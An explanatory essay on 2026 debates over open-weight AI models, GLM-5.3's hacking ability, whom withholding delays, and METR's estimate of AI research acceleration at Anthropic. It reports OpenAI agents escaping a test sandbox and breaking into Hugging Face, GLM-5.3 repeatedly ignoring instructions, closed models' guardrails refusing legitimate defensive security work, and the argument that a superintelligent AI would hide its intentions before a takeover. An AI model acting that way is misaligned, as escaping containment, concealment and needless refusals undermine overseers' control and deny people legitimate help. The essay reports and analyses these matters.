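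Lambert agreed with Ball that open models would delay the most powerful AI, and thought the delay was good. He expected it to give society more time to solve the problems that new capabilities bring, and to leave a few companies with less power. He did not expect it to stop Anthropic and OpenAI from being among the world's most valuable companies. Open weights can therefore appeal to people who want to approach the singularity more slowly, provided the models are not too dangerous to release.

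An accelerationist who accepts Ball's argument has a harder choice. Verdon wanted open models to trail the leading companies' models only slightly, so that no company could dominate. But if Ball is right, a small gap also threatens the profits that pay for the next model. A six-month gap might allow both competition and investment, but nobody can set the gap in advance, and it may need to grow as models become more expensive.

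### Amodei, Sacks and their interests

Critics took Anthropic's absence from the letter as support for a ban on open weights. On 27 July Dario Amodei said in a statement for Anthropic that the company had never advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He said that keeping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but would not stop criminals from using those models.

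Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States, whether or not it published the weights. He also worried that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He proposed tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

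He disagreed with the letter's claims about safety. He argued that defenders do not always gain as much from a new capability as attackers do, and that biology may be the worst case. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine could take years. He wanted each open model to be tested to determine whether it was safe enough to release.

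Compulsory testing would probably still be harder on open-weight developers, for much the same reason that California's SB 1047 would have been. Anthropic can pass a test partly by monitoring its users and blocking harmful requests, while an open-weight model would have to be safe without those safeguards.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the Trump administration on AI, had supported open weights and accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. The argument resumed in August, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. According to Kahn, Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that burden the largest developers and exempt smaller ones. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much compute, but said open models solve only part of that problem because people still need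 compute to train and run them.

Sacks replied to the post that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. He predicted that models would sit in queues for approval while China went ahead without such limits. As Sacks saw it, Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, whereas Sacks thought it was "too powerful to centralize". But neither Sacks nor the letter's signatories had a complete answer to Amodei's point about compute. A free model reduces the power of the company that built the best model, but it does little to reduce the power of whoever owns the chips.

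Everyone in this dispute has a financial interest in it. Forlini doubted that any company opposing a ban did so purely on principle.

| Party | Position in July 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Published and signed the letter | Sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and some large customers are designing their own |
| Replit, which builds coding tools on other companies' models | Signed the letter | Pays less when models compete on price |
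| OpenAI | Signed after the first day | Sells closed models, but also wants to limit government control over releases |
| Anthropic | Did not sign; opposed a ban | Sells closed models, and would gain from limits on Chinese chips and distillation |
| Moonshot | Promised open weights | Needs foreign users, few of whom would pay for a closed Chinese model behind the frontier |
| David Sacks | Supported open weights | Invests in start-ups, which benefit from cheap models |

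OpenAI's signature shows that these interests do not predict every position. DW reported that the company had recently limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and a ban on Chinese models would have moved further towards letting officials decide which models people may use. Ball's post was awkward for a company about to sign the letter. His employer would gain if people believed him, but he had written in 2024 that frontier AI might one day be too dangerous to release openly, so he did not adopt that part of his view for his new job. He also opposed a ban.

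### What governments had done by December 2026

The United States tightened its policy on Chinese open-weight models but did not impose a general ban. Ball said that several federal departments had stopped their staff from using Chinese AI before K3 came out. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, replied that Congress had restricted only some uses of DeepSeek's models, with exceptions. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that Congress advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

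The measure most likely to slow Chinese developers was a Commerce Department rule on computing power that did not mention model weights. From 19 November, it required licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres abroad. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that losing all such access could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from six months to a year or more. By Ball's reasoning, this delay would help frontier development by giving American companies longer to profit from each model. If Verdon is right that progress depends on many independent searchers, the delay would hinder progress by slowing one of the best.

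On 8 July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had also talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. A little over a week later, Xi Jinping publicly supported open-source AI. Alibaba, which had kept its best models closed earlier in the year, then promised to open the weights of its new flagship. Lambert concluded that the Chinese government did not yet consider the risk serious. In November, the House committees that investigated Chinese models published their findings, which still described restrictions on foreign access as something Beijing had reportedly considered.

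Those findings appeared on 20 November in the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), after a seven-month investigation by the Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, looked at how Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor used Chinese open-weight models. They found that American businesses chose these models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best closed ones.

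The chairmen compared the models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American networks bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. They thought AI would be harder to trace, because anyone can modify a model, rename it and build it into another product. The comparison is weaker when it comes to dependence on the developer, because a company can keep running a downloaded model without the developer's help and risks losing access only to future versions. Hidden flaws are a more serious concern, since the chairmen warned that ordinary tests may miss them.

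*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of their twelve recommendations. These would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and require companies to record which models their products contain. They were proposals to Congress and the administration and had no legal force.

The chairmen found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete at the price and performance customers wanted, and their first group of recommendations was to build one. If Ball is right that open models earn too little to pay for their own development, an American one will need either public money or a sponsor such as Nvidia that profits from something else.

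## GLM-5.3: the open release of a model with advanced hacking ability

The American argument over Kimi K3 was largely about money and dependence on China. A month after K3 appeared, Z.ai (also called Zhipu), the company behind GLM-5.2, raised the question of misuse more directly by warning that its new model, GLM-5.3, was unusually good at hacking. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments in the meantime.

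*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Concordia later wrote guidelines with Z.ai, so it is not a fully independent judge. The weights were public by early September. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes a licence close to the very permissive MIT licence, except that the largest companies need permission.

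Z.ai said it had added software to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring work only if the company running the model uses them. Of these safeguards, someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals, and can remove them by fine-tuning. Z.ai could therefore use the two weeks to improve its own service and warn its partners, but could do much less about what happened after the release. Z.ai acknowledged that it would then have no control over how people changed or used the model.

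In the guidelines that Concordia wrote with Z.ai, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that one person can remove a model's safeguards and share the altered version with everyone else, and that the developer cannot make anyone install a correction. They conclude that developers of open-weight models should become cautious at lower levels of dangerous ability than developers of closed ones.

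They also think that misuse of the largest open models will mostly come from well-resourced attackers, because running and altering such models takes a lot of compute and skill. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights. At one byte each, they need about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But a criminal can rent large enough machines or pay a company that hosts the model and does little to vet its customers. Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion weights, while it was still holding back the main one.

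### From finding a flaw to exploiting it

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2, which it had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. For the new version, Z.ai had the model practise finding security flaws in simulated environments. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai then used it to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old.

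Finding a flaw is useful to both attackers and defenders, but an attacker must also turn it into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make someone else's computer do what the attacker wants. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws. This was slightly above the 83.8% it reported for Claude Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's best model that only vetted organisations can use. On ExploitBench, which tests the writing of exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 78.0%.

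ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. It awards points for progress through five tiers, from triggering a flaw to running any command the attacker likes, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% can therefore include points for flaws it only partly exploited. Kimi K3 scored 32% in CAISI's test without ever reaching the top tier.

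The score more than doubled in two months, from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had not been aiming for this. Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding flaws, and its ability to exploit them grew even faster. If the two skills are this closely linked, a developer can't easily build a model that is excellent at checking code but poor at attacking it.

In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Nathan Lambert had already warned against reading too much into such scores, because many laboratories buy training data aimed at the benchmarks where they are behind. He did not think Z.ai had done this enough to spoil the model. Z.ai's own results also included a less flattering test of how many attacks a model could develop, according to Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen. With a two-hour limit, Mythos 5 finished 181 tasks and GLM-5.3 only 105. When the limit was six hours,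 the totals were 247 and 130. The extra four hours raised Mythos 5's total by 36% and GLM-5.3's by 24%, so GLM-5.3 fell further behind when both models had more time.

### What the outside assessments found

Anthropic published its own assessment on 29 September, mainly comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. It had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic had given that model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before criminals had anything similar. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that this head start was over.

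In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview produced 56 (14%). The number of attempts would fit ten tries at each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily produce a difference of six. A success rate of about one in eight is still a concern because an attacker can run the model again until it succeeds.

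Anthropic found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak and judged that the release had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though it accepted that defenders could benefit too. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but CAISI, in an assessment published on 17 September, had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In July, CAISI and Britain's AISI had jointly tested Kimi K3 by counting the ExploitBench tasks in which it reached each stage of an attack. K3 did not run arbitrary code in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. Anthropic's 50 exploits therefore suggest a large jump for open-weight models in about two months.

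Other testers reached similar conclusions. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the most of any open model but fewer than the leading models. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits.

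Together, these results put GLM-5.3 roughly level with Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and clearly behind Mythos 5. GLM-5.3's weights came out between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which fits the lag of four to seven months that AISI had measured for earlier open models. The assessments are good evidence that openness spread a dangerous ability, but they do not measure how much harm followed.

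### Has anyone used it in a serious attack?

Lambert replied to Anthropic that nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3. That still appears to be true in early December 2026, about three months after the weights came out. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported criminals discussing GLM-5.2 on their forums, but that shows only interest. In August, the security firm Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios did not name the models behind the agents, and the attack came before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's main weights.

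How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone would know if an attacker had used the model. The best-documented attacks run by AI involved Claude, and Anthropic could describe them because it could see what its customers were doing. Nobody monitors a downloaded model that way. Investigators may recover the attacker's code but be unable to tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it.

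In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe thinks criminals will value this privacy most. Saxe argues that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, so a model that helps a little with many tasks could change it more than one that excels at a single task. Criminals could manage teams of AI agents that break into networks, stay hidden and spread, and no provider would be able to notice.

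Lambert's observation is still some evidence, because a large wave of damaging break-ins would probably show up in the number of victims even if nobody knew which model was responsible. But criminals need time to build new tools into their work, and three months is not long. The record so far makes an immediate catastrophe less likely, but it is little evidence for or against a gradual rise in ordinary crime.

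### The Hugging Face breach

The best evidence for open release comes from July 2026, a month before GLM-5.3. OpenAI's agents escaped from ExploitGym, an environment where OpenAI was testing their ability to exploit software, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with American frontier models, but their guardrails stopped them from helping, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

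The AI researcher Andrew Ng thought this contradicted what closed laboratories had been telling people. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, he points out that a closed model launched the attack, other closed models failed to help against it, and an open model did help. Keeping the weights private had not stopped OpenAI's agents from doing harm.

The refusals are understandable, because an investigator and an attacker who wants to reuse a piece of malicious code both need to know what it does and where it might go next. A guardrail often can't distinguish them from the request alone. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a milder case, in which the developers of an open-source tool called OpenWorker wanted AI to look for weaknesses in their own code. Claude Fable 5 refused, and GPT-5.6 Sol listed possible attacks but would go no further. The developers finished the review with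 GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

Weak safeguards therefore helped the defenders in both cases. The defenders needed a capable model that would answer them, but there are other ways to provide one. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic let registered organisations use models with fewer restrictions. But a company under attack may not have registered in time, and it may be reluctant to send evidence of a break-in to an outside provider. In this case, one of the obvious providers was OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack.

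The breach also supports the case for open models in general more than the case for GLM-5.3 in particular. Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, which was already public and much worse at writing exploits. Such analysis mostly requires reading code. Defenders sometimes need to build an exploit, for example to prove that a flaw is serious, but this case does not show that they needed the ability that worried Anthropic.

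### Whom withholding delays

Z.ai argued that an open world "must also have an open shield". Whether that is right depends partly on who would have had a similar model anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines this question with a mathematical model of three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a closed model or buy access through intermediaries. Ordinary defenders, such as small companies and volunteers who maintain software, have fewer ways to get such a model, and casual attackers have almost none.

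Suppose a developer withholds its model, and a group gains substitutes for it at a constant rate λ per year. After *t* years, the chance that a member of the group has one is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Immediate release raises that chance to 1, so it adds e^(−λ*t*) of the model's usefulness. Commey's baseline rate is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who wait just over a year on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who wait about 17 months. If the model is equally useful to everyone, the position after one year is:

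| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Added by immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Casual attackers | Close to zero | Nearly 1 |

Withholding the model therefore hurts defenders more than it hurts the attackers people fear most. This result holds unless the model is at least 1.28 times as useful to those attackers as to defenders. In Commey's baseline it is about 1.16 times as useful, which brings the first two figures closer together, to roughly 0.43 and 0.47. The difference is also very small soon after release, when hardly anyone would have found a substitute.

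The last row is the main reason the calculation does not settle whether release is good policy. Suppose that a defender with the model prevents exactly as much harm as a sophisticated attacker with it causes. Before counting casual attackers, the net benefit of release is then 0.50 − 0.39, or 0.11. Casual attackers gain almost the whole model, so release does more harm than good if together they cause more than about 11% as much damage with it as sophisticated attackers would. For GLM-5.3, the hardware requirement keeps some of them out, at least until someone offers a cheap service that runs the model for them.

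The harm from release may also last as long as copies of the model exist, while a developer that withholds a model can still release it later. The rates are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. Commey gives an example with the speeds reversed, in which defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and attackers at 0.2. Release then helps attackers about 3.7 times as much as it helps defenders.

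Commey then compares four policies using a wider set of costs and benefits. Under the baseline assumptions, giving selected defenders the model well before everyone else ranks first. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, permanent control is third, and release with minimal restrictions is clearly last. Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, release with safeguards ranks first most often, at 43.6%, but each policy ranks first under some of them. These shares are not probabilities that a policy is right, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. When Commey widens that range, permanent control ranks first almost as often as release with safeguards.

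This is less favourable to GLM-5.3 than the first calculation. If Anthropic is right about the safeguards, Z.ai's release was closer to the policy that ranks last than to the one that ranks second. However, safeguards that an expert can remove may still deter casual attackers, for whom release makes the greatest difference.

The model can also be used to judge the two-week delay. Selected defenders benefit only if they put their protection in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. At Commey's baseline rates, defenders take about five months on average, and a two-week head start has only a 9% chance of working. The chance rises to about 53% with a head start of four and a half months, roughly what Anthropic's partners had between Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Even an unlimited head start has only a 72% chance of working, because attackers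 sometimes find a substitute first.

In Commey's formula, each group's search is independent, but a release such as GLM-5.3 gives everyone a substitute on the same day. After that, withholding another model of the same ability delays almost nobody. Anthropic can still withhold a stronger model, but it can no longer keep hackers from getting a model about as good as Mythos Preview. One developer's decision to release therefore limits what all the others can achieve through caution. An article in Lawfare concludes that governments can't keep dangerous models from bad actors and should work on securing computer systems instead.

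Greg Brockman of OpenAI did not think defenders would have the advantage by default. On 17 August he warned that open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had signed the letter in favour of open weights.

### Alexander's case for waiting

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues, mainly for political reasons, that safety advocates should leave open weights alone until they cause visible harm. He believes the public hates making sacrifices to prevent a disaster but readily accepts drastic measures after seeing one, and he cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face breach. He considers the coalition for open weights strong and sincere, so he thinks fighting it now would use up advocates' influence and probably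 fail. He wants them to save that influence for dangers where, by the time of the first visible harm, it would be too late to act.

He does not think hacking is one of those dangers. Criminals might cause billions of dollars of damage, but that would prompt governments to act long before the internet collapsed. Or defenders might succeed, in which case an early ban would have given up the benefits of open weights for nothing.

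His argument is also stronger for hacking because defenders can use the same model to find and repair the flaws that an attacker could find with it, so a given model becomes less dangerous as people update their software. Many of the systems GLM-5.3 can break into today should be better protected by 2028. But this doesn't protect equipment that nobody updates, and new software will bring new flaws.

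Alexander's plan still has two problems. First, it needs people to recognise the first serious harm from open weights when it happens, and the attack on Taiwan shows how unclear the evidence can be. If nobody can tell which model an attacker used, the public may blame closed models or China, or not blame AI at all. Second, a ban imposed after the harm would stop only future releases. Governments could not recall the models already in circulation, and the longer they wait, the more capable those models will be.

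That level is rising faster than Alexander expected. He wrote in August that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and by the end of September Anthropic had judged that one already did.

If he is right about how governments react, people who want open weights to survive have their own reason to release them carefully. A ban prompted by hacking could end open releases altogether, which would matter even to an accelerationist willing to accept some extra hacking for faster progress.

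Alexander extends the argument to biological weapons with less confidence. Most people who have tried to use them failed, and the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. He also expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Someone whose anthrax letters would have killed one person might then kill two, and the government would panic while the danger was still small.

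Alexander admits the main weakness in his argument, which is that such attacks are so rare that none might happen in the short period between a small improvement and an enormous one. Going from twice as effective to about a thousand times takes nine more doublings. If AI doubled the effectiveness of attacks every four months, that would take three years. With one serious attempt every two years on average, the chance of getting no warning would be about 22%. If each doubling took two months instead, the chance would be about 47%. These rates are invented, but the warning becomes less dependable as AI improves faster.

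He answers that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone may alarm governments first. More attempts would help by giving more chances of a warning. But alarm over hacking would help only if governments responded with rules that also cover biology, which they may not do. A new virus also can't be patched like software, because vaccines are as slow as Amodei warned. Waiting for a small disaster is a much worse bet with biology, since one successful attack could spread far beyond its first victims.

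Alexander excludes an AI takeover from his argument. A superintelligent AI would have every reason to hide its intentions until it was confident of winning, and the research needed to prevent a takeover could take years, so people who waited for an attack would have no time to prepare. A closed model could do the same, so this danger is not specific to open weights. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

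Less capable systems may still give some warning, because they are not yet good at hiding what they do. OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into another company's computers, and people noticed. But that warning came from a closed laboratory, and it doesn't show whether a more capable system would be as easy to catch.

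## Anthropic's measured research speed-up and the evidence it withheld

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, so anyone with enough hardware can test it, but outsiders cannot freely test the models that Anthropic uses for its own research. To judge whether recursive self-improvement has begun, they depend on what the company lets them see. On 5 November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published the most detailed outside account so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

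### What METR could see

Until then, most of the public evidence came from Anthropic itself. The company reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could have without AI. Anthropic warned that both figures probably overstated the real gain.

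Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate what an eightfold increase in code means for research. Every economic model he tried gave a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone, even though coding is only part of a researcher's job. This assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and only Claude had checked the mathematics.

METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's use of such evidence in May, when it reviewed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The reviewers agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic had not established it. Anthropic's staff survey was small, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of the work.

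For the new assessment, a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free. Anthropic called the arrangement "employee-like access", but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

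### An estimate of about two

METR based its main public estimate on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. It compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. Bot Mutiny reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

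| What METR measured or judged | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers' models together | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own scores may be the better guide to its progress.

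The estimate also depends on models that the public cannot use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that the released models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and, in his view, makes that reading untenable.

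AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim was narrower, because it covered only well-specified tasks with clear criteria for success. Progress could be slower on the judgement that research also requires, such as choosing which experiments to run. Anthropic had some evidence that its models' judgement was improving too. It deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and had its models suggest a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had actually done. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time when it came from the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time when it came from Mythos Preview. When the researcher's next step had been a good one, it preferred the model's only about 20% of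 the time.

METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known researcher in the field, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that the staff found acceleration because they expected to, but it doesn't correct any faults in the benchmarks.

### What Anthropic removed

Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed information. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the removed information hard to describe without revealing it.

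Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow it down and the reasons for thinking AI had caused most of the speed-up. Readers can therefore check the benchmark estimate but not the two findings that matter most for predicting an intelligence explosion. The redacted evidence may not be conclusive, since METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

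Anthropic had given a more general reason for such secrecy in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, including information about compute and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would show the evidence to evaluators, who must not own shares in the company, and let them publish their conclusions.

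That explanation is convincing for training methods, but less so for how Anthropic described its speed-up in its August risk report, because knowing the figure would not help a rival train a better model. According to Benzinga (2026), the public version said that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace, and that Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative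 than "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speed-up. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. In early November Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

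### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

METR tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because their work is only one of the things that improve models. Cotra estimates the researchers' speed-up in three steps.

Models improve through better software and larger training runs, so if only software has sped up, it must account for the entire increase in the pace of progress. Suppose software used to supply half of progress and compute the other half. Software must then improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. If software used to supply two-thirds, it must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for a software speed-up of anywhere from two to three times.

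Better software in turn depends on both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, and a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping the same pace takes more labour over time. Cotra's rough figure for the present is therefore about ten times as much labour.

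It is as if each researcher did ten days of work every day. She stresses that this is different from giving each researcher nine assistants, who would spend much of their time coordinating. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold, but that is weak support for her estimate, since METR's earlier research found that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

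Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

### When the loop speeds up

Economists have a standard equation for this kind of problem. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, for example how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of training compute, and let *R* be the research input. Then:

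growth rate of *S* = constant × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles the growth rate. If it is 0.5, the growth rate rises by only 41%, perhaps because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's discoveries. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of software quality cuts the growth rate by 29% unless research increases.

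While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as a company can hire. Once AI does it, better software provides more or better researchers on the same chips. If *R* rises in proportion to *S*, the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(λ − β). Progress then accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller.

Acceleration can still start slowly. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of software quality takes about 7% less time than the last. In principle, infinitely many doublings would take only about fifteen times as long as the first, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. But after ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, progress would be only twice as fast as at the start, and by then the software might have reached a physical limit.

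Researchers can estimate λ/β from history because, under steady growth, it is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research input. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought modelled an explosion using a central value of 1.2 for λ/β and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes both an explosion, which requires a value above 1, and research that slows down even after AI takes it over.

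After METR's assessment, Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) thought an explosion was more likely, but he did not give a new ratio. He examined each link in the loop separately and concluded that he had greatly underestimated how much extra research labour a moderate improvement in AI provides. This matters because the simple equation assumes that research input rises only in proportion to *S*. If it rose with *S*^1.5, growth would accelerate whenever 1.5λ exceeded β. He also slightly raised his estimate of how much progress a given amount of research produces, because recent gains from reinforcement learning had come more easily than he expected.

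Davidson therefore expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he used to, but he is still unsure whether an explosion would follow. Even without one, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

### Whether compute holds the loop back

Research requires compute for experiments as well as labour, and AI can increase the supply of labour faster than anyone can add chips. In one of Greenblatt's models, the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so ten times as much labour with the same compute makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. If compute stays fixed while AI labour grows with *S*, progress accelerates only if β is below 0.55.

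Even this may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that researchers can always make up for some missing compute by thinking harder. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it from data on four leading AI developers. When they ignored the size of experiments, they got about 2.6, which means that labour can easily replace compute. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, they got roughly zero. In that case extra researchers add almost nothing without more compute, and automating their work cannot cause an explosion by itself.

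Davidson argues that METR's finding rules out the strongest version of this limit. He reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic's research labour grew faster and its compute did not, yet progress doubled. That could not have happened if experiments were already the binding constraint. But compute could still become the constraint later, which he always considered more plausible. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, so small experiments would never discover them. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is evidence against both possibilities, but Anthropic removed the supporting analysis.

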